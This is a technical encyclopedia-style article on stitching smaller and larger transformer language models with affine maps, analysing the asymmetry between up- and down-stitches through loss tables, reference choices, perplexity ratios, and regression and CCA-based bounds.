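# Asymmetry between stitching small language models into large ones and the reverse

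## What it means to stitch two language models

Model stitching joins two trained neural networks into one. The lower layers of one network process the input, a small adapter converts their output into a form the other network can use, and the upper layers of that other network produce the prediction. Only the adapter is trained, while both networks stay unchanged. When the two are language models of different sizes, the quality of the predictions depends on whether the lower layers come from the small model or the large one.

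Stitching comes from image recognition. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers to test whether separately trained networks capture the same visual information. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) developed the technique into a general measurement, and found that the lower layers of a wide image network could improve a narrower one, but a narrow network's lower layers could not improve a wider one.

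The central experiment on pairs of language models of different sizes is in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025). The NeurIPS version is titled *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*.

### The residual stream, width and depth

The language models here are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. Each block has an attention layer, which copies information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP layer (a small feed-forward network), which works on each vector separately. After the last block, the unembedding converts each vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

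The vector passed up through a transformer's layers is the residual stream, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, prefer to the older "embedding". Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back, so at any point the vector equals the original embedding plus everything the layers below have added. A transformer is easy to cut because its layers have no other channel between them, so the layers above the cut depend only on the residual stream vectors at that point.

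The length of the vector is the model's width, and the number of blocks is its depth. GPT-2 small, for instance, has a width of 768 and a depth of 12, while GPT-2 medium has a width of 1,024 and a depth of 24. A larger model in the same series is usually both wider and deeper, so it has more room to store intermediate results and more steps to compute them.

Stitching two language models requires a conversion between their vectors, even when the models have equal width. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating a model's whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave its behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to expect the seventeenth number in one model's vector to mean the same thing as the seventeenth number in another's. When Lenc and Vedaldi joined two image networks without a conversion, the error rate went above 99%.

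### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy loss

A language model is pretrained on a single task, assigning a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. Cross-entropy loss measures how well the model does this, and lower is better. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over positions and measured in nats.

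Suppose a model gives the true next token a probability of 0.5 at one position, 0.1 at the next and 0.02 at the one after. Its losses at those positions are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91. They average 2.30, the same as if the model had given the true token a probability of 0.1 every time. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8.

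Differences in loss correspond to ratios of probability. A model with a loss of 2.40 gives the true token, on (geometric) average, about 10% less probability than a model with a loss of 2.30. Gaps that look small in nats can be large compared with the gap between a small model and a large one. Excess loss measures how much stitching hurts performance. It is the stitched model's loss minus that of a reference model, and it changes a good deal depending on which of the two original models is the reference.

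### The stitch and its two directions

Call the smaller model A, with width d_A, and the larger model B, with width d_B. Let x be A's residual stream vector for some token just before a chosen block, and let y be B's vector for the same token just before a chosen block of B. A stitch is an affine map from one to the other: multiply by a matrix, then add a constant vector. There is one for each direction (x and y are row vectors here):

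up(x) = x P↑ + b↑, where P↑ is a d_A × d_B matrix and b↑ has d_B entries

down(y) = y P↓ + b↓, where P↓ is a d_B × d_A matrix and b↓ has d_A entries

An up-stitch runs the lower blocks of A, applies the up map, and then runs the upper blocks of B, so A is the source model and B is the target model. A down-stitch runs the lower blocks of B, applies the down map, and then runs the upper blocks of A, so B is the source and A is the target.

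Chen and colleagues stitched GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium together, cutting the small model before block 6 and the medium model before block 10, counting from zero. Their up-stitch runs six blocks of the small model, multiplies by a 768 × 1,024 matrix, and runs the last fourteen blocks of the medium model. Their down-stitch runs ten blocks of the medium model and then six of the small one. The matrix shapes alone make the two directions different. The up map's outputs can vary in at most 768 of the medium model's 1,024 dimensions, whereas the down map has to compress 1,024 numbers into 768.

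The map applies the same matrix to each token's vector separately, so it can't move information between tokens. It can rotate, stretch, mix and drop directions, but it can't do the kind of nonlinear computation that a transformer block does. The map is deliberately kept this simple because a more powerful adapter could learn the task itself and hide differences between the models. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by stitching a randomly initialised network into a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at late layers, so their simple stitching layers were not solving the task themselves.

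Other ways of combining models keep all the layers of both. *NinaXander* (2026), a paper on joining frozen language models with different architectures, describes one such system, the Bicameral Model, in which two language models run side by side through all their layers and exchange information through conversion networks. A stitched model never runs the source's upper layers or the target's lower layers, and nothing else makes up for them.

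### How Chen and colleagues train a pair of stitches

Chen and colleagues first chose three pairs of models, each from a single family, which is a series of models with similar design and training data but different sizes. The pairs were Pythia with 70 million and 160 million parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The Pythia models are an especially clean case because *Pythia* (2023) describes a suite with the same data ordering and architecture across several orders of magnitude of scale.

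Models in one family also share a tokenizer, and the recipe depends on this. Both models split a given text into identical tokens, so each vector in A has an obvious partner in B. With different tokenizers, it can be unclear which vector should map to which. Tedeschini's master's thesis at the University of Bologna, *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, gives the example of one tokenizer keeping "sunglasses" whole while another splits it into "sun" and "glasses". Stitching is also harder between independently trained models. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that affine maps between such models preserve performance only at the final one or two layers, and that success depends on tokenizer compatibility. Chen and colleagues' results from mid-depth cuts may therefore not carry over to arbitrary pairs of models.

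For each pair of models, they choose a layer in the smaller model and find the layer in the larger one whose states correlate best with it. They then run both models on the first 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and record the two residual stream vectors for each token. Samples are at most 512 tokens long (128 for Gemma, to save compute), which gives at most about 92 million pairs of vectors for the smaller families. They exclude special tokens, such as the beginning-of-text marker, from the training data.

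Training fits the up map and the down map together on these recorded pairs. Both bias vectors start at zero. The optimiser is Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.0001, and two passes over the data are enough for the maps to settle. For each token, the quantity to minimise is a sum of four mean squared errors (MSE, the average squared difference between the entries of two vectors):

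L = MSE(up(x), y) + MSE(down(y), x) + α · MSE(down(up(x)), x) + α · MSE(up(down(y)), y)

The first two terms measure reconstruction error, which is how far the up map's output is from B's own vector for the token and how far the down map's output is from A's. The terms weighted by α penalise round trips that do not return a vector to its starting point, whether it goes from A up to B and back or from B down to A and back.

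If α were zero, the problem would split into two separate ordinary linear regressions, one per direction. The penalty links the maps, so each one predicts a little less accurately but is a better inverse of the other. Since B is at least as wide as A, a vector from A can in principle be mapped to B's space and back exactly. A vector from B has to pass through A's narrower space, so it can be recovered exactly only if B's states vary in no more than d_A directions. Chen and colleagues tried several values of α, compared the resulting cross-entropy losses, and used 1 in all their experiments.

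The stitched model is meant to predict the next token, but this formula measures reconstruction error instead because it takes less compute to train on. Reconstruction error needs only the stored vectors, whereas training directly on cross-entropy would mean sending gradients back through the upper halves of both language models at every step.

Bansal and colleagues define the quality of a stitch as the lowest task loss that any map of the permitted kind can reach. With the shortcut, Chen and colleagues' maps minimise a different quantity, so the cross-entropy they report is an upper bound on that lowest loss, and a better affine stitch may exist for the same pair of layers.

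The shortcut of training on reconstruction error also makes it less likely that a stitch will score well without reproducing the target's real states. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained stitches between small image networks and got high accuracy even when the sending layer sat much later in its network than the receiving layer did in its own. They suspected that the stitches were producing states that differed from the ones the receiving layers normally get but happened to give similar outputs. Reconstruction error instead penalizes any departure from the real states.

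For the test, Chen and colleagues ran the joined models on the next 1,000 samples of OpenWebText, which the maps were not trained on, and computed ordinary next-token cross-entropy. They did this for the up-stitch, the down-stitch, and the round trip in each direction, where the model that starts the computation also finishes it. All of the data is general web text. They note that the stitches were never trained on chat formatting, and they suspect that this hurt some of their later experiments on instruction-tuned models.

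### Why people stitch models, and why direction matters

One reason to stitch two models is to test whether they represent text in compatible ways. If a map as simple as an affine one can carry a state from one model to the other and the target still predicts well, the two models must arrange much of the same information similarly. Chen and colleagues treat this as evidence for a weak form of universality, the hypothesis that good models trained on the same data come to share features.

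The direction of stitching matters because two models may be compatible in only one direction. Common similarity scores, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the statistical structure of two sets of states, give the same number in either direction. Bansal and colleagues note that such a score can show that two representations are far apart but not that one is better. Stitching can show that one is better, because it may work in place of the other without the reverse being true.

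The asymmetry can also appear without a difference in size. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, stitched pairs of tiny language models that had the same number of layers but different activation functions, the nonlinear step inside each MLP layer. One model in each pair used GeLU, a common choice, and the other used SoLU, which suppresses small neuron outputs and amplifies large ones. At every layer they tried, feeding SoLU states into a GeLU model raised the loss more than feeding GeLU states into a SoLU model. They conjectured that SoLU reduces the effective capacity of the hidden layers.

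They also stitched each model to itself, a control that any measurement of this kind could use. The correct map is then the identity, which adds no loss, so any loss that remains comes from imperfect training of the stitch. Both mixed stitches added more loss than the GeLU model stitched to itself, which suggests that poor optimisation doesn't fully explain their loss.

The other reason to stitch is to save computation. Researchers build tools that work on a model's residual stream, and some take a lot of computation to train. One is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few active features from a large learned list. Chen and colleagues estimate that training one on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model took about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Training the stitch took about 1.4 × 10¹⁵, or roughly 1% as many (both figures leave out the computation needed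 to record the states). Researchers would like to build such tools on a small model and move them to a large one. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) applies the same idea to steering vectors, which are directions added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, and uses affine maps to steer large models with small ones.

The maps needed to move a tool from the small model to the large one depend on whether the tool reads states, writes to them, or both. A probe, which is a simple classifier that detects some property of the text from a state, only reads. The large model's state therefore goes through the down map, and the small model's probe runs on the result. A steering vector writes, so it goes through the up matrix P↑ (without the bias, because it is a direction, not a position). A sparse autoencoder reads and writes, so the large model's state goes through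 the down map, the autoencoder rewrites it, and the result goes back through the up map. A borrowed probe can't detect anything the down map drops, and a borrowed steering vector can push the large model only along directions that the up map reaches.

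## The loss measured in each direction

Chen and colleagues measured the next-token loss of each stitched model and of the two intact models it was made from. The losses below are in nats and come from the June 2025 preprint of their paper. Each is an average over the held-out web text, at most 512,000 tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs and at most 128,000 for Gemma 2.

| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Up-stitch | Down-stitch |
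|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All six stitched models have a higher loss than both of the models that supplied their layers. The GPT-2 up-stitch comes closest, with a loss 0.01 nats above GPT-2 small's, but it does much more computation, running twenty blocks to GPT-2 small's twelve. The Pythia up-stitch replaces the smaller model's last three blocks with eight blocks of the larger model, and its loss is 0.39 nats higher than the smaller model's.

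The up-stitch's raw loss is 0.22 nats lower than the down-stitch's for Pythia and 0.27 lower for GPT-2, but 0.55 higher for Gemma 2. Chen and colleagues instead compare the directions by the percentage increase in loss over the target model. By this measure the up-stitch is worse in all three pairs, with increases of 27%, 11% and 39%, against 17%, 9.1% and 8.3% for the down-stitch.

### Which model to compare against

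Both statements are correct. They differ because the second compares the up-stitch with the larger model and the down-stitch with the smaller one. The next table gives the excess loss under three choices of reference model, with the up-stitch's figure first in each cell.

| Reference | Pythia, up / down | GPT-2, up / down | Gemma 2, up / down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.92 / 0.21 |
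| Smaller model | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.01 / 0.28 | 0.76 / 0.21 |
| Source model | 0.39 / 1.07 | 0.01 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.37 |

A little algebra connects the rows to the raw losses. Write U and D for the losses of the up-stitch and the down-stitch, and L_A and L_B for the losses of the smaller and larger models alone. With the target as reference, the up-stitch's excess minus the down-stitch's excess is

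(U − L_B) − (D − L_A) = (U − D) + (L_A − L_B)

The last bracket is the difference in loss between the original smaller and larger models, which doesn't depend on stitching. The larger model's loss is lower by 0.46 nats for Pythia, 0.30 for GPT-2 and 0.16 for Gemma 2. The Pythia up-stitch has a raw loss 0.22 lower than the down-stitch, but its reference model's loss is 0.46 lower, so the up-stitch is 0.24 worse relative to its reference. For GPT-2 the two terms nearly cancel, and the up-stitch is worse by 0.03. Only for Gemma 2 do both terms count against the up-stitch, which is worse by 0.71.

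Subtracting the smaller model's loss from both stitches' losses leaves their order unchanged. It does change the size of the up-stitch's penalty, which is almost zero for GPT-2.

Each reference suits a different question. The target model is the right comparison for testing whether the source model's state can stand in for the target's own, because the stitched model and the target share the same upper blocks and differ only in what those blocks receive. This is what most people mean when they ask how compatible two models are. The drawback is that in an up-stitch, the small model's lower layers have to make up for everything the larger model's lower layers would have done.

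The small model is the relevant baseline for someone who already has it and wonders whether finishing the computation in a larger one would improve its predictions. With these maps and cuts, it did not in any of the three pairs.

The source model is the natural reference for a third purpose, measuring how much the loss rises when a model's upper layers are replaced. By this measure the down-stitch does badly for Pythia and GPT-2, where it replaces the upper layers of the better model with those of the worse one. The Gemma 2 pair again shows the opposite pattern, with a rise of 0.76 for the up-stitch and 0.37 for the down-stitch.

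Chen and colleagues interpret their results as showing that performance is "consistently bottlenecked by the worse (generally smaller) model A". This fits the GPT-2 up-stitch, whose loss almost exactly matches the small model's. The other two up-stitches have losses 0.39 and 0.76 nats higher than the small model's. A limit set by the small model would explain why they don't beat it, but not why they are so much worse.

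The target reference has another weakness, which particularly affects the down-stitch. *Linear operators between language model families*, an undated public repository of code and results for linear maps between models, warns that a stronger source can give a stitch better perplexity than its target, and that this is a failure to recover the target rather than a success. In a down-stitch the source is the stronger model, so its lower layers may pass on something useful that the small model would never have computed, offsetting part of the damage from a poor match. A down-stitch excess of 0.21 nats could therefore be the sum of a larger loss and a gain, and cross-entropy alone can't separate them. The repository's remedy is to also report, for every stitch, the KL divergence from the target's predictions (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) and how often the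 two models agree on the most likely token. The table of stitched losses in Chen and colleagues has only cross-entropy.

### Nats, percentages and perplexity

Nats are hard to get a feel for, and many researchers convert them to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Excess loss converts directly:

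perplexity of the stitched model ÷ perplexity of the reference = e^(excess loss)

With the target model as reference, the ratios are as follows.

| Pair | Up-stitch | Down-stitch |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 2.34 | 1.84 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.51 | 1.23 |

The Gemma 2 up-stitch has a perplexity of about 27, compared with about 11 for the intact 9-billion-parameter model. The geometric mean probability it gives to the true next token is therefore 60% lower than the intact model's. The corresponding reduction in Chen and colleagues is 39%.

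Percentage changes in cross-entropy are misleading because the loss is already a logarithm. Adding 0.3 nats multiplies perplexity by 1.35 whatever the starting loss, but it counts as a 15% rise from a loss of 2 and a 7.5% rise from a loss of 4. The percentage is relative to a loss of zero, which would require perfect prediction of every next word, and no model of ordinary text can achieve that.

Percentage increases distort the comparison between pairs. The up-stitches for Pythia and Gemma 2 raise the loss by nearly the same amount, 0.85 and 0.92 nats, but the percentages are 27% and 39% because Gemma 2 9B starts from a lower loss.

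Expressing the excess loss as a percentage also always makes the up-stitch look worse relative to the down-stitch, because the larger model has the lower loss and the up-stitch's excess is therefore divided by a smaller number. For GPT-2, the up-stitch's excess is about 11% bigger than the down-stitch's in nats (0.31 against 0.28) and about 23% bigger in percentages (11.2 against 9.1), so roughly half of the apparent asymmetry in that pair comes from the division.

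Chen and colleagues describe the stitched predictions as "close to ground truth", and the abstract of the NeurIPS version calls the representation spaces of small and large models "highly similar" (only "similar" in the preprint). Perplexity ratios of 1.2 to 1.4 arguably support these descriptions, given how simple the maps are. But two of the three up-stitches have ratios above 2, which are harder to describe as close.

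Perplexity measures uncertainty per token, and tokenizers from different model families split text into pieces of different lengths, so the ratios for Gemma 2 and Pythia aren't quite comparable. The two models in each pair share a tokenizer, so the comparison between the two directions is sound.

### Loss recovered

Excess loss doesn't show how much the stitch achieved, because there is no indication of how bad things would have been without any useful state at all. Loss recovered fills this in. It is widely used for sparse autoencoders, and it applies to stitches without modification. Let S be the loss of the stitched model, L the loss of the intact target model, and Z the loss of the target model when something has destroyed its state at the cut:

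loss recovered = (Z − S) / (Z − L) = 1 − (S − L) / (Z − L)

A value of 1 means the stitched model predicts as well as the intact target, and 0 means it predicts no better than if the state were destroyed.

There are two usual ways to destroy the information at the cut. Zero ablation replaces every residual stream vector there with zeros, and mean ablation replaces each one with the average vector over some body of text. Both leave the upper blocks with no information about the particular text. A vector of zeros is also unlike anything those blocks received in training, so zero ablation can produce a very high loss and make every stitch look good by comparison. Mean ablation keeps the vector closer to those the blocks received in training, and tends to be the stricter test.

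The published losses include no ablation of either kind, so nobody can compute loss recovered from them. The Pythia up-stitch, with S = 3.99 and L = 3.14, shows how much the result would depend on the missing number. The stitch would recover 88% of the gap if ablating the larger model's state gave a loss of 10, but 70% if it gave a loss of 6. In both cases, the stitched model's perplexity is 2.34 times the target's.

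Comparing the two directions requires two ablations, one in each target model, to measure the gap in loss between the destroyed and intact states. The up-stitch and the down-stitch recover equal shares of their gaps when the ratio of their excess losses equals the ratio of the gaps. For GPT-2 the ratio of excess losses is 0.31 / 0.28, or 1.11. If destroying the state raised GPT-2 small's loss by 4 nats and GPT-2 medium's by more than about 4.4 nats, the up-stitch would recover the larger share, and the order of the two directions would flip. For the order to flip in Pythia, the larger model's gap would have to be more than 1.4 times the smaller model's, which is possible. For Gemma 2 it would have to be more than 4.4 times, which seems unlikely. The ablations need no training and only one extra evaluation run per target model.

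### How far the numbers go

The evidence consists of three pairs of models with one pair of layers each, tested on one kind of text.

The smallest difference in the table is also the least certain. Relative to their targets, the GPT-2 up-stitch is 0.03 worse than the down-stitch. That figure combines four published losses, each rounded to two decimal places and so off by up to 0.005, which means the true difference could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05. Chen and colleagues also don't report how much the losses vary when the maps are trained from different random seeds. The variation may well be small, since fitting an affine map to tens of millions of vectors is fairly stable. But the maps are trained to minimise reconstruction error, while the losses in the table are cross-entropy, and two maps with nearly the same reconstruction error can still differ in cross-entropy. For GPT-2, it's safer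 to say that the two directions increase the loss by about the same amount relative to their targets.

The table includes only one trained network of each size, so its results may also reflect the seeds used to train the models themselves. Pythia 70M trained from different starting weights might be easier or harder to stitch, and separating that variation from the effect of size would require a set of retrained models.

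The up-stitch is clearly worse under every reference only for the Gemma 2 pair, which also differs from the other pairs in several ways. The models are much larger and have a different design, and the text samples are 128 tokens long instead of 512. Chen and colleagues also cut the Gemma models at about three quarters of their depth, because they wanted those stitches for steering experiments, but cut the others nearer the middle. As a result, the 9-billion-parameter model contributes only its last nine blocks to the up-stitch, and the 2-billion-parameter model contributes only its last six to the down-stitch. Any of these differences could explain the larger asymmetry, so the three rows don't establish a trend with scale.

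The way they picked the layers isn't neutral either. They say they chose the smaller model's layer arbitrarily. They then matched it to a layer in the larger model using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which discards the noisiest directions of two sets of vectors and measures how strongly the rest are linearly related. SVCCA takes little compute, but it doesn't measure stitching loss, so the chosen pair may not be the best one for either direction of stitching. Starting from a layer of the larger model and searching the smaller one could have given a different pair.

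The maps were both fitted and tested on OpenWebText, so the losses could differ on other text. The linear maps in the repository *Linear operators between language model families* were also fitted on OpenWebText, but between models of different families. They explained 44% of the variance in the target's states on OpenWebText and 17% on computer code, beyond what the current token's identity explains. If stitches within a family degrade in a similar way, the excess losses in both directions would be higher on code, though not necessarily by the same amount in each.

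### Other measurements

A proper replication would stitch another small model and large model in both directions and report the loss of each stitched model. Brown and colleagues stitched tiny GeLU and SoLU models in both directions, but these had the same number of layers, so the results show that asymmetry can arise without a difference in depth and don't settle the effect of size. *Linear operators between language model families* maps in both directions between Qwen2.5-1.5B and the much smaller GPT-2, but its summary of results compares the directions by variance explained, not by the loss of a stitched model.

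Tedeschini reports stitched losses for three pairs of models from different families, but only with the larger model as the source. He wanted the source to have more parameters so that its states would be rich enough, and his method of sharing one tokenizer also required the target to have the larger vocabulary. His stitch uses the source's sparse autoencoder to turn the state into a list of features, an affine map to convert them into features of the target's sparse autoencoder, and the target's autoencoder to turn those back into a state. Unlike Chen and colleagues, he trained the map directly on next-token prediction.

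| Source → target | Target alone | Stitched | Excess loss | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B → Qwen2.5-3B | 2.23 | 3.26 | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3-8B → Gemma-2-2B | 2.42 | 3.27 | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Gemma-2-2B | 2.42 | 3.26 | 0.84 | 2.3 |

These are rises of 35% to 46%. Tedeschini's stitches run from larger to smaller, so the matching results from Chen and colleagues are their down-stitches, where the loss rose 8% to 17%. His stitches are much worse, with 0.84 to 1.03 nats of excess loss compared with 0.21 to 0.61. Tedeschini calls his results comparable to those of Chen and colleagues, but he is comparing them with stitches in the opposite direction, from a smaller model into a larger one.

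This doesn't count against the Chen results, since the setups differ in nearly every other way too. The models come from different companies and have different tokenizers, and the sparse autoencoders also lose some information. He also had to restrict the data to sequences of 32 tokens that both tokenizers split in the same places. Without that restriction, the same three stitched models had losses between 10.4 and 11.4, close to the roughly 12 that uniform guessing over their vocabularies would give.

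Average loss can also be a poor guide to benchmark scores. Tedeschini tested the stitched models on HellaSwag, where a model has to pick the most plausible of four endings to a passage. A variant of the Llama-to-Qwen stitch, with the autoencoder parts and the map trained together as one block, got 66% right, against 71% for Qwen2.5-3B alone, even though the stitched model's perplexity was 2.7 times as high. His explanation is that the benchmark only requires the right ending to have a lower loss than the wrong ones, so a badly calibrated model can still rank them correctly.

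On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, the opposite happened. The three pairs have almost identical stitched losses, but the two with Llama as the source scored above chance in some configurations, while the Qwen-to-Gemma pair never did. He suggests that the states of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 may be incompatible in some way that doesn't affect Llama 3, and says that finding the cause would require testing a full set of pairings, including the reverse ones.

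## How well each model's state predicts the other's

A stitched model's loss depends on how closely the map's output matches the target's own state, and on how much the remaining error affects the target's later layers. Matching the states is a regression problem, so linear algebra gives the smallest reconstruction error that an affine map can reach in each direction. This minimum usually differs between the two directions, even when the models have equal width.

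### The smallest possible error

The row vectors x and y are the small and large models' states for the same token. Three covariance matrices describe how these states vary over a body of text. Σ_xx is the covariance matrix of x, Σ_yy is the covariance matrix of y, and the entry in row i and column j of Σ_xy is the covariance between the ith number of x and the jth number of y. Σ_yx is the transpose of Σ_xy.

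The map predicts y as xP + b. Whatever the matrix P, the best b is the one that makes the average error zero. The expected squared error is then

error(P) = tr(Σ_yy) − 2 tr(PᵀΣ_xy) + tr(PᵀΣ_xx P)

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The error is lowest where its derivative with respect to P is zero, which happens when Σ_xx P = Σ_xy. So the best matrix is P = Σ_xx⁻¹ Σ_xy, and putting it back into the formula gives

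smallest up error = tr(Σ_yy) − tr(Σ_yx Σ_xx⁻¹ Σ_xy)

The first term is the total variance of the large state, and the second is the part of that variance that the small state explains. Their ratio, second over first, is the fraction of variance explained. Swapping the letters gives the down direction:

smallest down error = tr(Σ_xx) − tr(Σ_xy Σ_yy⁻¹ Σ_yx)

Both formulas use the same cross-covariance between the models, but they start from different totals and divide out different source covariances, so the results need not agree.

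Chen and colleagues' maps can't have lower errors than these, and theirs are slightly higher because the round-trip penalty pulls the maps away from the pure regression solution. Their objective averages the squared error over the entries of the target vector, dividing by 1,024 for the GPT-2 up map and by 768 for the down map. Raw mean squared errors in the two directions are therefore on different scales, and the fraction of variance explained is the better comparison.

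### Where an up-stitch can't reach

Every output of the up map is the constant b plus a weighted sum of the rows of P, so the outputs all lie in an affine subspace (a flat surface that need not pass through the origin) whose dimension is at most the small model's width. For GPT-2, this leaves at least 256 directions in which the output has the same value for every token.

The resulting error depends on how much the large model's states vary outside the subspace. For squared error, the best 768-dimensional subspace passes through the mean state and spans the 768 directions with the most variance, so no up map can have a smaller error than the total variance in the remaining 256 directions. If the large states hardly vary in those directions, this minimum is close to zero, and the difference in width barely affects reconstruction. The same limit applies to a sparse autoencoder moved from the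 small model to the large one.

### A worked example

Suppose the large state has three independent coordinates, y = (y₁, y₂, y₃), with variances 9, 4 and 1. The small state has two coordinates, x = (y₁, y₂ + q), where q, a quirk of the small model, has variance 1 and is independent of the large state. Both states have a total variance of 14 (9 + 4 + 1 for the large one and 9 + 5 for the small one).

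The up map recovers y₁ exactly. The best estimate of y₂ is 0.8 times the small state's second coordinate, because 4 of that coordinate's 5 units of variance come from y₂. This leaves an error of 0.8. Nothing in the small state is related to y₃, so all of y₃'s variance of 1 remains as error. The total error is 1.8 out of a total variance of 14.

For the down map, y₁ and y₂ are available exactly, and only q is missing. The error is 1 out of 14.

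The up error has two sources. One unit comes from y₃, and this is the smallest error that two dimensions allow, since they can capture at most the variances of 9 and 4. The remaining 0.8 comes from q blurring y₂, which would happen at any widths.

Extra width alone doesn't reduce the up error. If the small state gains a third coordinate, r, that is unrelated to the large state, the two models have equal width and the floor disappears, but the up error is still 1.8 because r doesn't help predict y₃. The width floor is only a lower bound, and the error can be well above it when the small state lacks the information needed to predict the large one.

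### Why symmetric measures give one answer

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a direction in each space such that the two projections correlate as strongly as possible, then for a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The resulting correlations are the singular values of the matrix

Σ_xx^(−1/2) Σ_xy Σ_yy^(−1/2)

Exchanging the models transposes this matrix, which leaves its singular values unchanged. In the example, the canonical correlations are 1 for y₁ and √0.8 ≈ 0.89 for y₂ against y₂ + q.

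The link between CCA and the regression error shows exactly what the symmetric score leaves out. The fraction of variance explained is a weighted average of the squared canonical correlations, where the weights are the target's variances along the matching directions:

up: (1 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1) / 14 = 0.871

down: (1 × 9 + 0.8 × 5) / 14 = 0.929

The correlations are the same in both directions, but the weights differ, and y₃ appears only in the up calculation. CCA discards the weights because it rescales every direction to unit variance before comparing.

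Linear CKA takes account of variance, but its value stays the same when the models are exchanged. It is the sum of the squared entries of Σ_xy divided by the product of the Frobenius norms of Σ_xx and Σ_yy, and exchanging the models only swaps the two norms.

| Measure in the example | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest reconstruction error | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Fraction of variance explained | 0.871 | 0.929 |
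| Mean squared canonical correlation, over two pairs | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Linear CKA | 0.95 | 0.95 |

SVCCA, which Chen and colleagues used to pair up layers, is a variant of CCA and is symmetric too.

### Rank and exact mapping

A map with no error is possible only if the source varies in enough directions. Robin Chan and colleagues (2024), in *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders*, prove a version of this for language encoders, which are functions that turn text into a vector. They define an encoder's rank as the dimension of the space its vectors span, and the distance from one encoder to another as the smallest worst-case error, over all texts, that an invertible affine map can approach. If the distance is zero, the source's rank must be at least as high as the target's.

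The proof picks texts whose target vectors are linearly independent and span the target's space. Vectors close enough to these are also independent. So if mapped source vectors can come arbitrarily close to the target's, the source must supply at least as many independent directions. (Adding a constant can raise the dimension of a span by one, so the count works cleanly only after subtracting the mean from each set of states.)

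The theorem assumes encoders of equal width, but padding the smaller model's vectors with zeros lets it apply to models of unequal width. The states of GPT-2 small have a rank of at most 768. If the states of GPT-2 medium have a higher rank, no exact up map exists. The theorem doesn't guarantee an exact map in the other direction. In the worked example, the down map fails to recover q even though the large state has rank 3 and the small one rank 2.

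Stitches are never exact in practice. Robin Chan and colleagues tested whether rank predicts the size of the error, using the MultiBERTs, 25 copies of the encoder BERT-base trained from different random seeds, and two other encoders, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. All are 768 wide. They fitted an affine map from every encoder to every other on sentences from standard language-understanding tasks, and scored each map by its largest error on any sentence.

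Some encoders were easier to map to, largely regardless of the source. In early layers the same encoders were easy targets on every task, but in later layers the easy targets varied by task. Width can't explain the asymmetry because all the encoders have the same width, and architecture can't explain it among the 25 BERTs.

Rank seems to explain part of the asymmetry. On three tasks, encoders with a lower numerical rank (the number of singular values above a small threshold) were significantly easier to map to, with rank correlations of 0.31, 0.39 and 0.61. Numerical rank did not correlate significantly with how easy an encoder was to map from. But when the researchers artificially reduced encoders to between 20% and 90% of full rank, the errors were roughly the same in both directions. They suggest another possible cause, that some encoders may be approximately linear combinations of others,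 which would make them easy to map to without making them good to map from.

The score is also an absolute error, so a target whose states are more spread out will tend to have larger errors from every source, even if each source explains the same share of its variance as it does for other targets. Some of the "easy" encoders may have less variance to explain.

### Round trips measured in loss

Mapping a state into the other model's space and back distinguishes information the maps lose from information that was never in the other model's state. Chen and colleagues ran this test on all three of their model pairs. In the table, "large → small → large" is the round trip that starts and ends in the large model.

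| Pair | Large → small → large | Large model alone | Excess | Small → large → small | Small model alone | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.29 | 3.14 | 0.15 | 3.62 | 3.60 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 2.81 | 2.77 | 0.04 | 3.07 | 3.07 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.66 | 2.36 | 0.30 | 2.53 | 2.52 | 0.01 |

Mapping the small model's state into the large model's space and back raises the small model's loss by less than 1% in every pair. Any up map that sends different inputs to different outputs can be undone, whatever the large model represents, and the round-trip penalty favors such maps. The small increase in loss therefore doesn't show that the large model's space contains everything in the small model's state.

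In the worked example, the regression solution multiplies the small state's second coordinate by 0.8 on the way up, so the coordinate comes back 20% too small. If the up map multiplies by 1 instead, the round trip is perfect, and the small model's quirk comes back intact even though the large model has no counterpart to it. The up error rises only slightly, from 1.8 to 2, because the map now writes all of q where the large model's own state holds y₂.

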